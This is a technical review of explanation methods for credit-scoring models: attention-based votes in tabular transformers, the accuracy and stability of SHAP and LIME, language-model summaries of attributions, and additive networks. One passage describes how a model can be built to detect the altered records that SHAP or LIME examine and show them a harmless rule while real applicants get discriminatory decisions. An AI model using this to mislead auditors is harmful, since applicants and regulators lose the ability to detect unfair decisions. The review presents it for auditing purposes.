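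An earlier version, TabPFNv2, keeps a vector for every cell of the table and alternates the two directions of attention. Row attention mixes the cells of different borrowers within a column, and column attention mixes the cells of one borrower. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, asked whether the row weights account for its predictions. They took the weights from the new case to the past cases in the tenth of the network's 12 layers and used them to hold a vote. For a loan, with $y_i = 1$ if past borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, the vote is

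$$\hat p(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^{(h)}\, y_i$$

If the weights are 0.7 on a borrower who defaulted, 0.2 on one who repaid and 0.1 on another who defaulted, the vote for default is 0.8. This is weight times value again, but the value is now a recorded outcome, so zero simply means that the borrower repaid.

Across 49 datasets, the vote had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's own probabilities. Two of the datasets are standard credit tables. The correlation was 0.971 on credit-g, which has 1,000 German applicants and 20 features, and 0.966 on credit-approval, which has 690 credit card applications and 15 features. These are the only tests in this section on tables that the papers identify as credit data, and credit-approval records whether applications were approved, not whether borrowers repaid.

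To check the correlations, Biloš and colleagues included an artificial dataset with random labels as a negative control, since no feature can predict the outcome there. They also shuffled the rows of each dataset 1,000 times to see what correlations arise by chance. These shuffles showed that a high correlation is weaker evidence on some tables than on others. The result for credit-g was 6.4 standard deviations above the shuffled average, but the result for credit-approval was only 2.6 above it. On a dataset called "Is-this-a-good-customer", a correlation of 0.976 was just 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

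Correlation also does not measure whether the estimates are close in level. Votes of 20%, 30% and 40% correlate perfectly with model outputs of 5%, 30% and 55%, yet a lender that refuses applicants above 45% would accept the third applicant based on the vote and refuse them based on the model's output. Across all 49 datasets, the vote classified 80.4% of cases correctly and TabPFNv2 classified 85.4% correctly. This 5.0-point gap exceeds the 3-point limit that Biloš and colleagues set for a faithful description, although 40 of the 49 datasets individually passed their combined test.

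Single heads are much less reliable than the full vote. On credit-g, the six heads' votes correlated with the model's output at 0.95, −0.43, 0.62, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.94. The past borrowers most similar to an applicant in the second head would tend to have outcomes opposite to the model's prediction.

### Changing the weights and the labels

Biloš and colleagues went beyond correlation by replacing the attention weights in the network's tenth layer with equal ones. Accuracy on ten classification datasets fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, about what a model would get by always predicting the most common class. The voting account predicts this result, because with equal weights every applicant gets the same vote, the share of defaulters in the context. Shuffling the labels of the past cases similarly reduced accuracy to 49.7%.

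So TabPFNv2 needs these weights, but disabling the non-attention part of any one layer was at least as damaging. Biloš and colleagues call the attention necessary but not sufficient, and they present the vote as a description of the model's behaviour, not of its internal computation.

Another of their interventions is less convincing. They reversed the labels of the past cases that lie closest to many others, reasoning that this should especially hurt a model that predicts by a vote among past cases. TabPFNv2 lost 3.9 points of accuracy, and an ordinary neural network trained on the same corrupted data lost 2.8. But boosted trees, which don't use such a vote, lost 4.8.

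The interventions also operate on a whole layer or a large group of past cases, and the results are average accuracies. None of them tests whether the borrower with the largest weight changed the prediction for a particular applicant. Such a test would remove that borrower from the context, or reverse the borrower's recorded outcome, and run the model again for the same applicant. It would take little computation, since these models need no retraining.

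The vote is not a general property of tabular foundation models either. On TabICLv2, a competitor with slightly higher accuracy, a vote taken from the attention weights was right in 47.0% of cases, compared with 86.4% for the model itself. Biloš and colleagues reached 85.4% with a different rule, averaging the final vectors of the past cases in each class and assigning each new case to the class with the nearest average. For a loan, the corresponding explanation would be that the applicant resembles the average defaulter more than the average borrower who repaid, and it would not point to any individual past borrowers. A lender would have to repeat this work for its own model. The study did not cover TabPFN versions after v2 because their licences ruled them out.

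### What "similar borrowers defaulted" tells an applicant

Where the model's prediction works as a weighted vote of past borrowers, the weights support an explanation that column attention cannot, such as "the model put this applicant's risk at 80% because most of the weight fell on past borrowers who defaulted." This explanation shows what raised the estimate, and a loan officer can look up those borrowers.

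The row weights don't show what makes the applicant similar to other borrowers. The applicant may match them on utilisation, income, recent credit inquiries or some combination, and the weights are the same in each case. The applicant therefore can't learn from the weights what to change.

The row weights follow similarity between the network's internal vectors more closely than similarity between the records themselves. Across the 49 datasets, the ordinary distance between two records explained a median of only 17% of the variation in the row weights, while the distance between the network's internal vectors one layer earlier explained 49%. An applicant who saw the records of the supposedly similar borrowers might reasonably object that they look nothing like their own.

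The explanation also depends on the context. If a lender replaced last year's borrowers with this year's in the context, both the explanation and the decision could change, even if the applicant's record stayed the same.

Column attention in the same network does not show which features led to the match. By the tenth layer, TabPFNv2 has mixed information from cells across rows and columns many times, so a weight on the income column no longer refers only to this applicant's income. To find out which features led to the match, the lender would have to change them and run the model again, as post hoc methods do.

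## Tests of post hoc explanations on credit models

Post hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME do not require the model's internals to be interpretable, so a lender can apply them to both boosted trees and transformers. However, their feature scores depend on how the method changes the input record, and tests on credit data show that the scores can be useful without being exact.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

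Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither utilisation nor a late payment, 1 with either feature alone and 4 with both. Adding utilisation raises the output by 1 if the late payment is absent and by 3 if it is present. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be added, so utilisation receives (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The late payment also receives 2, and the two values sum to the full output of 4.

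Each feature's SHAP value of 2 is its share of the total, not the effect of any single change. Removing either feature from the full record lowers the output by 3, and adding either one alone raises it by 1. Adding both raises it by 4, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits this extra 2 equally between them.

With $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

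$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a Banco de España study, illustrate this with a loan model that uses income, loan size and card payments. To value income, SHAP adds it to an empty record, to loan size, to card payments, and to both together. The four effects get weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. With 24 features there are more than 8 million such sets for each feature, so general-purpose versions of SHAP sample them, and another sample can give slightly different values.

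SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from other borrowers, and if features are correlated, the attributions can depend on which borrowers it uses. In a simple example, half of all borrowers have both a high balance and high utilisation, and the other half have neither. The model outputs 1 for a high balance and 0 otherwise, and ignores utilisation. Its output for a borrower with a high balance is 0.5 above average, and SHAP divides this 0.5 between the two features. If SHAP draws missing values without regard to the rest of the record, balance receives 0.5 and utilisation 0. If it draws them only from borrowers who match on the known features, each feature receives 0.25, because high utilisation alone implies a high balance.

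Independent draws correctly show which field the model uses, but they create the impossible applicants described earlier. An applicant who read either list without knowing which kind it was could easily misunderstand it.

### What LIME fits

When LIME fits its simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of a record, it gives more weight to copies close to the original. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write the fit as

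$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-\lVert z-x\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $z$ is a copy, $f$ is the lender's model and $g$ is the simple formula, usually a linear one. The penalty $\Omega$ discourages long formulas, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of $g$ are slopes, so unlike SHAP values they need not add up to the prediction.

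A straight line can fit badly even very close to the applicant. In the invented network from earlier, the log-odds for an applicant with a late payment are flat up to a utilisation of 0.15, then rise by 4 per unit. For an applicant at exactly 0.15, a line fitted to a symmetric set of copies that vary only in utilisation has a slope of 2, which is wrong in both directions. *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions* (2020) shows LIME fitting a straight line through a similar kink. In its tests on a default model, repeated LIME runs explained the same borrower in similar ways, but the explanations were uninformative when the model had 100 variables. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) kept only the 20 most important features of its credit data, partly because LIME would fail with many more.

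### Synthetic borrowers with known risk factors

Alonso and Carbó generated 250 credit datasets in which they set the importance of every feature. Each had roughly 50,000 to 150,000 loans, 45 to 100 features and a default rate of 3% to 7%. They made a feature less important by giving defaulters and non-defaulters more similar values for it, or by adding noise, missing values and outliers. They trained XGBoost and a deep network with four hidden layers on each dataset. They then compared the true ranking of the features with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance, but did not test LIME.

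Their measure, rank-biased overlap, is based on how many features two rankings share at each depth, with more weight given to the top. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical. In the version that concentrates on the top features, the first ten get about three quarters of the weight.

| Model and method | Whole ranking | Mostly top features |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.897 | 0.663 |
| XGBoost, permutation importance | 0.861 | 0.564 |
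| Deep network, SHAP | 0.840 | 0.558 |
| Deep network, permutation importance | 0.836 | 0.555 |

The scores for whole rankings are inflated because any two complete lists of the same features must overlap heavily near the end. The other column is more informative. Two random orderings of 71 features, the median number here, would score about 0.19 on it, so SHAP did much better than chance. But SHAP's scores for XGBoost ranged from 0.337 to 0.867 across datasets. In one dataset with 76 features, SHAP correctly ranked the most important feature first but placed the true second and third features 10th and 15th.

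SHAP's advantage over permutation importance was statistically significant for XGBoost but not for the deep network. This may be because the networks learned less of the true rule, since their average AUC was 0.831 against 0.881 for XGBoost, rather than because SHAP explains deep networks less well. Alonso and Carbó also used different versions of SHAP for the two models.

The "truth" is somewhat arbitrary too, since it adds up four unlike properties with equal weight. The correlations between features stayed within about 10%, far lower than in a real credit file. Alonso and Carbó's shorter account, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), gives an example with a correlation of 0.4 among the ten most important features. SHAP again ranked the top feature correctly, but it placed the second and third features 3rd and 8th. That is only one dataset,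 and all of these rankings are averages over borrowers, so they don't show how often SHAP would give the wrong reason for a particular refusal.

### Checking an explanation against known rules

A more direct test uses a model whose workings are known. In *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network that converts exactly into rules, such as "no mortgage accounts and a grade of D or worse". Three sub-networks handle the loan, the borrower's credit history and other personal information. On 100,000 Lending Club loans, the network's AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.930 for the best boosted trees and 0.731 for a single decision tree. One of the network's inputs is the amount of the last payment, which a lender cannot know when deciding on an application, so these figures are weak evidence about real lending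 decisions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then applied Anchor, a post hoc method that looks for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. For one borrower whom the network classified as a defaulter, Anchor's conditions included a loan amount of at least 9.5, in the paper's transformed units, but none of the rules this borrower satisfied used the loan amount. The researchers conclude that Anchor was wrong and that post hoc methods are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

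The example does not support such a broad conclusion, and Anchor may have been right. One rule in the paper counts in favour of individual borrowers with a loan amount below 9.2 and a last payment of at least 8. If this borrower met the other two conditions, a smaller loan would have activated that rule, even though no active rule mentioned the loan amount. A list of active rules leaves out those that a borrower narrowly missed. Chen, Wang and colleagues could have settled the matter by lowering the loan amount and running the network again.

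### Rare defaults and retrained models

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, tested the stability of LIME and SHAP explanations for random forests and XGBoost, using UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. Both kinds of explanation became less stable as they made defaults progressively rarer. They found similar results on two public credit datasets. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) extends the approach to logistic regression and neural networks.

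One likely cause is that the training data contain few defaults. If 1% of 10,000 borrowers default, the model has only 100 defaulters to learn from, and replacing a handful of them may change it noticeably. The problem would then be partly in the model, and a faithful explanation should change when the model does.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured how much explanations change when the data stay the same. They trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, varying only the random seed. The models' AUCs ranged only from 0.774 to 0.781. For each model, they ranked 79 columns by total absolute SHAP value.

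The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September, the latest month, ranked second in 93. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. An indicator for the use of revolving credit in August took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. The overall agreement score was still 0.98 out of 1, so a summary across all columns can hide large movements in some of them.

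Smaller changes near the top of the ranking could matter more to applicants. The amount paid in September fell outside the top four columns in 22 of the 100 models. If a lender lists four reasons for a decision, retraining the model with a new seed could replace one of them. However, the rankings in this study cover all accounts together, and explanations for individual borrowers may be more or less stable. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) uses perturbed data to reach the related conclusion that predictive performance alone does not make a model reliable.

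Built-in explanations can also be unstable. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights varied between random seeds, and correlated features can make a scorecard's coefficients unstable. Stability does not imply faithfulness, since a method that always gave income as the reason for a decision would be perfectly stable even if the model ignored income.

### When SHAP and LIME disagree

Explanations of a single trained model can also differ. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern on 32,581 consumer loan applications, using an ensemble of boosted trees and a neural network. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but the rank correlation among those eight was 0.43. LIME's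 top feature, owning a home outright, ranked 11th under SHAP. Some of this disagreement could be sampling error, because Pratama and Tseng explained predictions for 100 applicants with SHAP and only 50 with LIME.

They also treat it as a warning when a feature's sign changes between applicants. SHAP gave income its more common sign for only 53% of applicants, which they compare to a coin flip. Such a split would be normal even in a scorecard. If higher income lowers risk and the comparison is with an average borrower, income counts in favour of people who earn more than average and against people who earn less. A sign is unreliable only if it changes for the same applicant when the method or the model is run again.

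More troubling, the record of a previous default ranked 16th of 17 features, although it was a leading predictor in their logistic regression. They argue that the lender's loan grade already reflects the borrower's default history, so the ensemble uses the grade instead. A refusal notice that named the grade would then describe the model accurately but leave out the default that had lowered the grade.

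### Models built to mislead SHAP and LIME

Because LIME and many versions of SHAP score unrealistic records, a dishonest lender can build a model that behaves differently on them. In 2020, Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of the form

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real applicant} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule $f$ discriminates, while $\psi$ uses only a harmless feature. A separate classifier learns to tell real records from the altered copies that the explanation method generates, and it sends the real ones to $f$ and the altered ones to $\psi$. Real applicants therefore receive discriminatory decisions, but most of the records that LIME or SHAP examines go to the harmless rule. On German Credit, one of the datasets tested, $f$ used gender. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

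The attack needs deliberate effort, so it does not show that ordinary credit models mislead SHAP, but an auditor cannot rely on a clean SHAP chart from a lender with something to hide. Pruthi and colleagues showed much the same for attention, so building the explanation into the network does not prevent such manipulation. Auditors can make the attack harder by comparing real applicants who differ in few respects, because those records should trigger the rule the lender actually uses.

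### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Sarpong and Commey summarise a result by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorems are more specific than that. They concern methods with two properties, which SHAP has:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output.
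- *Linearity*: the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.

The theorems also require the class of possible models to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near an applicant can vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere. Under these conditions, answers based on the attributions cannot be guaranteed to be better than random guesses for some questions about the model's behaviour near the applicant, such as whether slightly lower utilisation would reduce the estimated risk.

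For example, suppose a model's only feature is utilisation, and its score is 0 at a utilisation of 0 and 1 at the applicant's utilisation of 0.9. With zero as the reference, completeness requires the SHAP value to be 1, whether the score rises steadily between those points or climbs to 1.5 at a utilisation of 0.7 and then falls back to 1. But paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's score in the first case and raise it in the second.

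These are worst-case results, so they do not show that SHAP usually fails on credit models. If a lender constrains the model so that predicted risk rises whenever utilisation rises, the second shape is impossible and the direction is known in advance. The theorems do not cover LIME because it is not complete, although its slopes can be wrong for other reasons. To answer a question about a specific change, the lender can make that change to the record and run the model.

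### Language models that put attributions into words

Most applicants get little use from a list of signed numbers, so some developers ask a language model to turn it into prose. In an August 2026 audit, Pratama and Tseng checked one such text. The applicant was a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Their ensemble estimated a 94% probability of default. They gave Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the applicant's details, the four largest attributions with their signs, and instructions to explain the result.

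Phi-2's text gave the applicant's age, income, housing and venture as reasons for the risk. This was correct for housing, but the other three had negative attributions, meaning they lowered the estimated risk. Age was not among the four factors Phi-2 had received. The text also left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution (+0.33) and was the obvious problem, since the loan equalled a year's income.

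This is one failure by a small and now dated model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng suggest three automatic checks: every feature in the text must be on the supplied list, every stated direction must match the sign of its attribution, and the largest factor must appear. A fixed template would replace any text that failed. These checks would have caught this error, but they compare the text only with the attributions. Here the attributions were averages of SHAP and LIME scores, which ranked the features differently. A text could therefore pass and still misdescribe the ensemble.

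In a February 2026 study, Geng and colleagues tested separately whether language models could copy an explanation and whether they could generate one. They first gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a ranked list of features and asked for the same list back. The 3,000 outputs contained one mistake, a feature name with "2 Months" instead of "2 Years". They then withheld the ranking, gave the models only the borrower's details and the estimated probability of default, and asked for the four most important features.

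| Average share of the four features identified | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6–20% | 10–23% |
| Two worked examples | 18–52% | 20–38% |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would identify 17% on average, so without examples the language models did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. The reference ranking may partly explain the poor logistic regression results. It multiplies each coefficient by the borrower's value for that feature. Unless the values were centred first, this compares the borrower with somebody whose credit score is zero. The reference for XGBoost was SHAP, which has its own limitations. Still, the language models had no access to the credit model's calculations, and there is no reason to expect general knowledge about lending to reveal them.

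The near-perfect copying is consistent with the failure of Phi-2. Geng and colleagues asked only for feature names in order, so their test could not detect a reversed sign. A language model can get the direction of a feature's effect wrong once it has to write sentences.

### The case for post hoc methods

Some of these problems have good solutions. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly for tree models, which removes the sampling error. For an additive model, if the values of missing features are drawn independently of the known ones, each feature's SHAP value is its own term in the model minus the average of that term. SHAP and the built-in explanation then agree because they are the same calculation.

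Alonso and Carbó also list a set of properties that only the Shapley value satisfies. The contributions add up to the total, features with identical effects receive equal shares, a feature that never changes the output receives zero, and the values for combined models add up. A lender that has to divide a score among its inputs has a principled reason to use the Shapley value, provided the lender also states how it treats missing features and which borrowers it compares the applicant with.

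Treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block, as Sudjianto and Burakov do, also helps, because SHAP never has to separate them. The block's value can differ from the sum of the three separate values. Suppose a model outputs 6 if balance, utilisation and a late payment are all present, and 0 otherwise. Treated separately, each receives 2, so the two card fields total 4. If the card fields are grouped, the group receives 3 and the late payment receives 3. Both results are valid, but the lender should choose the groups before seeing which grouping gives more convenient reasons.

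A lender can test its SHAP explanations by running the code on a scorecard with known contributions, repeating the calculation with new samples, and retraining the model to see which reasons stay the same. For an individual refusal, it can change the features named in the explanation to realistic values and check that the estimated risk falls. Even one of these checks would make most published uses of SHAP in credit risk more convincing.

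### Why agreement is a poor test

Some studies instead measure agreement between explanation methods. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares four models of bond default: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost. For each model, it averages each feature's LIME and SHAP contributions over the test bonds, then uses the correlation between the two sets of averages to assess the model's interpretability.

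Judging a model's interpretability by whether LIME and SHAP agree makes it depend on two methods whose accuracy is in question. A logistic regression is readable whether or not they agree, since anyone can compute each feature's contribution from the coefficients. If the two methods disagree, at least one of them measures something different or is wrong, and the regression is not at fault. Another problem is that the LIME averages keep their signs, so a feature that strongly raises the risk of half the bonds and lowers the risk of the rest could average out near zero.

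Scoring a built-in explanation, such as attention, by its agreement with SHAP and LIME would be circular in the same way. Researchers usually build explanations into a network because post hoc methods may be unreliable, but using those methods as the standard means assuming they are reliable enough. High agreement could also result from a shared mistake, such as spreading importance across correlated fields.

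Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because SHAP and the built-in explanation can rank two features in opposite orders and both be correct. In the earlier scorecard, changing the comparison borrower made the late payment a larger reason than utilisation. To judge a built-in explanation, researchers need evidence that does not depend on another explanation, such as a known formula or the model's output after a realistic change to the record.

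## Neural credit models whose contributions can be read exactly

A lender can avoid many of the difficulties with attention and SHAP by building a network that, like a scorecard, computes its score as a sum of terms, one for each feature's contribution. The contributions can then be read directly from the model instead of being estimated afterwards. Such a network may predict less accurately than an unrestricted one, and its exact terms can still be ambiguous.

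### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read. In Rudin's view, a post hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it would be the same model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

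Even an explanation that matches every prediction may use different features from the model. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions while misdescribing the model.

In a one-layer attention network with a linear output, the attention weights times their values add up to an applicant's exact score, so they explain that score without reproducing the whole model. The claim that no explanation can be fully faithful is therefore too broad. It is strongest against methods such as LIME, which fit a second model to the first.

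Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data have meaningful features, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well after preprocessing. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Rudin allows that some applications may need a black box, but had not encountered one in financial risk assessment or elsewhere.

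Critics usually object that a readable form leaves out the interactions that make complex models accurate. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) say in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* that additive networks often perform worse than boosted trees and transformers.

### Additive networks

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} f_j(x_j)$$

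Here $z$ is the log-odds of default, and $f_j$ receives only feature $j$. An analyst can plot each $f_j$ as a curve. Unlike a scorecard's straight line, the curve can be flat in one range and steep in another. Explainable boosting machines have the same form but build each curve from small decision trees.

Take an invented network with three features and a starting value of −3.

| Feature | Learned curve | Applicant | Contribution |
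|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0 up to 0.3, then rises by 3 per unit | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Late payments in the past year | 0 for none, 1.2 for one, 1.6 for more | 1 | +1.2 |
| Age of credit file | 0.6 below 2 years, 0 from 2 to 10, −0.4 above 10 | 12 years | −0.4 |

The log-odds are −3 + 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, which gives a default probability of 40%. If the applicant reduced utilisation to 0.5, its contribution would fall from 1.8 to 0.6 and the default probability would fall to 17%. The lender can read this from the curve because no other term changes. In RETAIN, changing one input can alter the weights on all the others.

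GAMI-Net adds a short list $S$ of feature pairs:

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)\in S} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, describe its three constraints. Sparsity limits the number of terms. Heredity allows a pair term only if at least one of its features has its own term. Marginal clarity discourages pair terms from repeating effects that the single-feature curves capture. An analyst can plot each pair term as a heatmap. If a pair term added 0.5 to the log-odds for applicants with both a late payment and utilisation above 0.5, the applicant's log-odds would be 0.1 and the probability about 52%.

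### Curves that can only rise

Lenders usually want the estimated risk never to fall when, for example, the number of late payments rises. In an ordinary network, the slope for one feature depends on all the others, so a full check must cover every combination of values. In an additive network, the slope of the log-odds is $f_j'(x_j)$ whatever the other values are, so it is enough to check each curve once. A training penalty can do this:

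$$\lambda \sum_{j \in M} \int \max\big(0,\, -f_j'(x)\big)^2\, dx$$

Here $M$ is the set of features that should raise the risk, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) uses the additive structure to penalise violations of monotonicity in credit scoring. The paper reports that training takes about as much computation as for an ordinary additive network and that accuracy matches that of fully connected networks. A penalty does not guarantee that every curve rises, but the lender can plot the curves to see any remaining dips.

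Another design rules out dips altogether. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2021) describe a model from Duke University's entry to a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The data were the same home equity applications that Modarres and colleagues used, with 23 features and about 10,000 applicants.

One feature is an external risk estimate, where higher values mean lower risk. An applicant receives 0.768 points for a value below 81, another 0.595 below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. Everyone with a recorded value also receives −1.094. An applicant with a value of 33 therefore gets 1.799 points, and one with a value of 73 gets 0.269. Training cannot make any of the steps negative, so a worse estimate never lowers the score.

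The model groups its features into subscales, applies a non-linear function to each subscale's total, and combines the results. The points add up exactly within a subscale, but a feature no longer makes one fixed contribution to the log-odds, because its effect on the final score depends on the other features in its subscale. A reader can still follow the whole calculation.

### Why exact contributions can be ambiguous

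Suppose a credit file contains two measures of card use that are nearly equal for every borrower. Any function $h$ can move from one curve to the other without noticeably changing the predictions:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) \approx \big[f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)\big] + \big[f_2(x_2) - h(x_2)\big] \quad \text{when } x_1 \approx x_2$$

For the applicant's two measures of heavy card use, one trained network might give contributions of 1.8 and 0, another 0.9 and 0.9, and a third 3.0 and −1.2. Each pair is exact for its own network, but in the third, one measure of heavy card use seems to count in the applicant's favour. The total is 1.8 in each case, so reporting the two measures together is safer.

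A lender can also drop one of two highly correlated features. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) started with the 25 most important features in LendingClub data and removed the less important feature from highly correlated pairs, unless it was in the top ten, until 20 remained. An explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.6725 with these features, about the same as the 0.6720 it had with the original top 20.

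Interactions cause a different ambiguity, because the reasons given for an applicant's score can depend on the other borrowers. Suppose that half of all borrowers have utilisation above 0.5, a tenth have a late payment, and the two are independent. An analyst may require the pair term to average zero along each feature, to separate pair effects from single-feature effects. The applicant's 0.5 then divides into 0.05 for utilisation, 0.25 for the late payment and 0.225 for the pair, with 0.025 subtracted from the starting value. If half of all borrowers had late payments, the division would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, with 0.125 subtracted. The applicant's score is the same in both cases.

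A pair term can also mislead when read on its own, because it is a correction to the separate curves for its two features. In the model that Schwartz and colleagues trained, the pair term for loan amount and income was higher for small loans to high earners than for large loans to low earners, which suggests that the small loans are riskier. They say that this contradicts basic financial reasoning, although the separate curves looked sensible. But if the curves together understate the risk of small loans to high earners, the correction should be positive, and only the sum of all three terms shows the risk the model assigns. Including as many as nine pair terms improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%, so leaving them out would be reasonable here.

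### ReLU networks as sets of linear models

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, ·), as their only non-linear step. Each unit is either on or off for a given applicant. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is a linear formula:

$$z = b_r + w_r \cdot x \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in region } r$$

The invented two-feature network from earlier has two regions. Where its single unit is off, the log-odds are −3. Where the unit is on, they are

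$$-6 + 4 \times \text{utilisation} + 2.4 \times \text{late payment}$$

An applicant with utilisation of 0.9 and a late payment has log-odds of exactly −6 + 3.6 + 2.4 = 0. But reducing utilisation to zero lowers the log-odds by 3, not 3.6, because the applicant moves into the other region. The coefficients are therefore accurate for small changes but can be inaccurate for larger ones.

Sudjianto and Zhang applied this idea to a sample of 16,000 residential mortgages from 2004 to 2014. Fewer than 1% of the original loans defaulted, so they built a sample with equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. They kept all observations of each loan in the same part of the data split. Their network had two hidden layers of five units and produced 62 regions, 14 of which contained only one case or one outcome.

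They merged these into three regions and fitted a logistic regression in each. The test AUC was 0.8388, compared with 0.8316 for the original network. The largest region held about 85% of the cases, and its main features were the credit score and the forecast loan-to-value ratio. Delinquency status mattered most in a high-risk region, while a low-risk region depended heavily on whether the loan came before or after the financial crisis.

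Sudjianto and Zhang conclude that most of the original regions were redundant. The result is encouraging but not strong evidence of better accuracy. They report no uncertainty estimates, and elsewhere they report an AUC of 0.8429 for the original network, higher than the merged version's. They also did not test an opaque model on the same data split for comparison. The merged version still uses the original network to assign each borrower to a region, so the regression coefficients don't explain why a borrower belongs in the high-risk group.

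### A transformer with single-feature effects

Thielmann and colleagues add readable curves to the FT-Transformer. Their NAMformer takes each feature's vector $e_j$ before attention mixes it with the others, and sends it both to a small network of its own and to the transformer:

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} f_j(e_j) + G(e_1, \dots, e_J)$$

An analyst can plot each $f_j$ in NAMformer because its input comes from one feature. The term $G$, which contains the transformer and its output layers, remains opaque. If the $f_j$ terms and the starting value give an applicant log-odds of −0.4 and $G$ adds 0.9, the result is 0.5, a probability of 62%. The plots and the starting value explain only the −0.4, so a lender using the model should report the size of $G$ for each applicant.

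The split is not unique without a further constraint, since $G$ receives every feature and could reproduce any of the curves. Thielmann and colleagues address this by randomly dropping terms during training, so that each curve has to be useful without some of the others. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\beta_0 + f_k,\; \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_k])\big] \le \frac{R - R_{-k}(1 - p_k)}{p_k}$$

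Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $R$ is its average during training, $p_k$ is the probability that only curve $k$ remains, and $R_{-k}$ is the average loss in all other cases. The right-hand side is the loss when curve $k$ predicts alone, which training can reduce directly only if $p_k > 0$.

With the 23 features of the FICO data, dropout almost never leaves a given curve as the only active term. If each term drops out independently with a probability of 0.1, the chance is about one in 10²³. At 0.5, the highest rate Thielmann and colleagues considered when tuning, it is still below one in ten million. The guarantee therefore means little for a credit dataset with this many features.

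Their simulations are better evidence. On data with nine single-feature effects and a strong interaction, one version of NAMformer recovered the true curves with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 for an ordinary neural additive model and 0.33 for an explainable boosting machine. But the simulated features were independent, unlike those in a credit file. The target $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_k]$ is the average outcome among cases with a given value of feature $k$, so if heavy card users also pay late more often, the curve for card use will include some of the effect of late payment.

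### Accuracy on credit tables

The table gives AUCs from three datasets, with the best additive model from each study.

| Data | Linear or logistic model | Additive model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | 0.754 | 0.783 (boosting machine) | 0.781 (XGBoost) |
| LendingClub | 0.665 | 0.674 (boosting machine) | 0.669 (XGBoost) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.850 | 0.864 (one-layer network) | 0.867 (two-layer network) |

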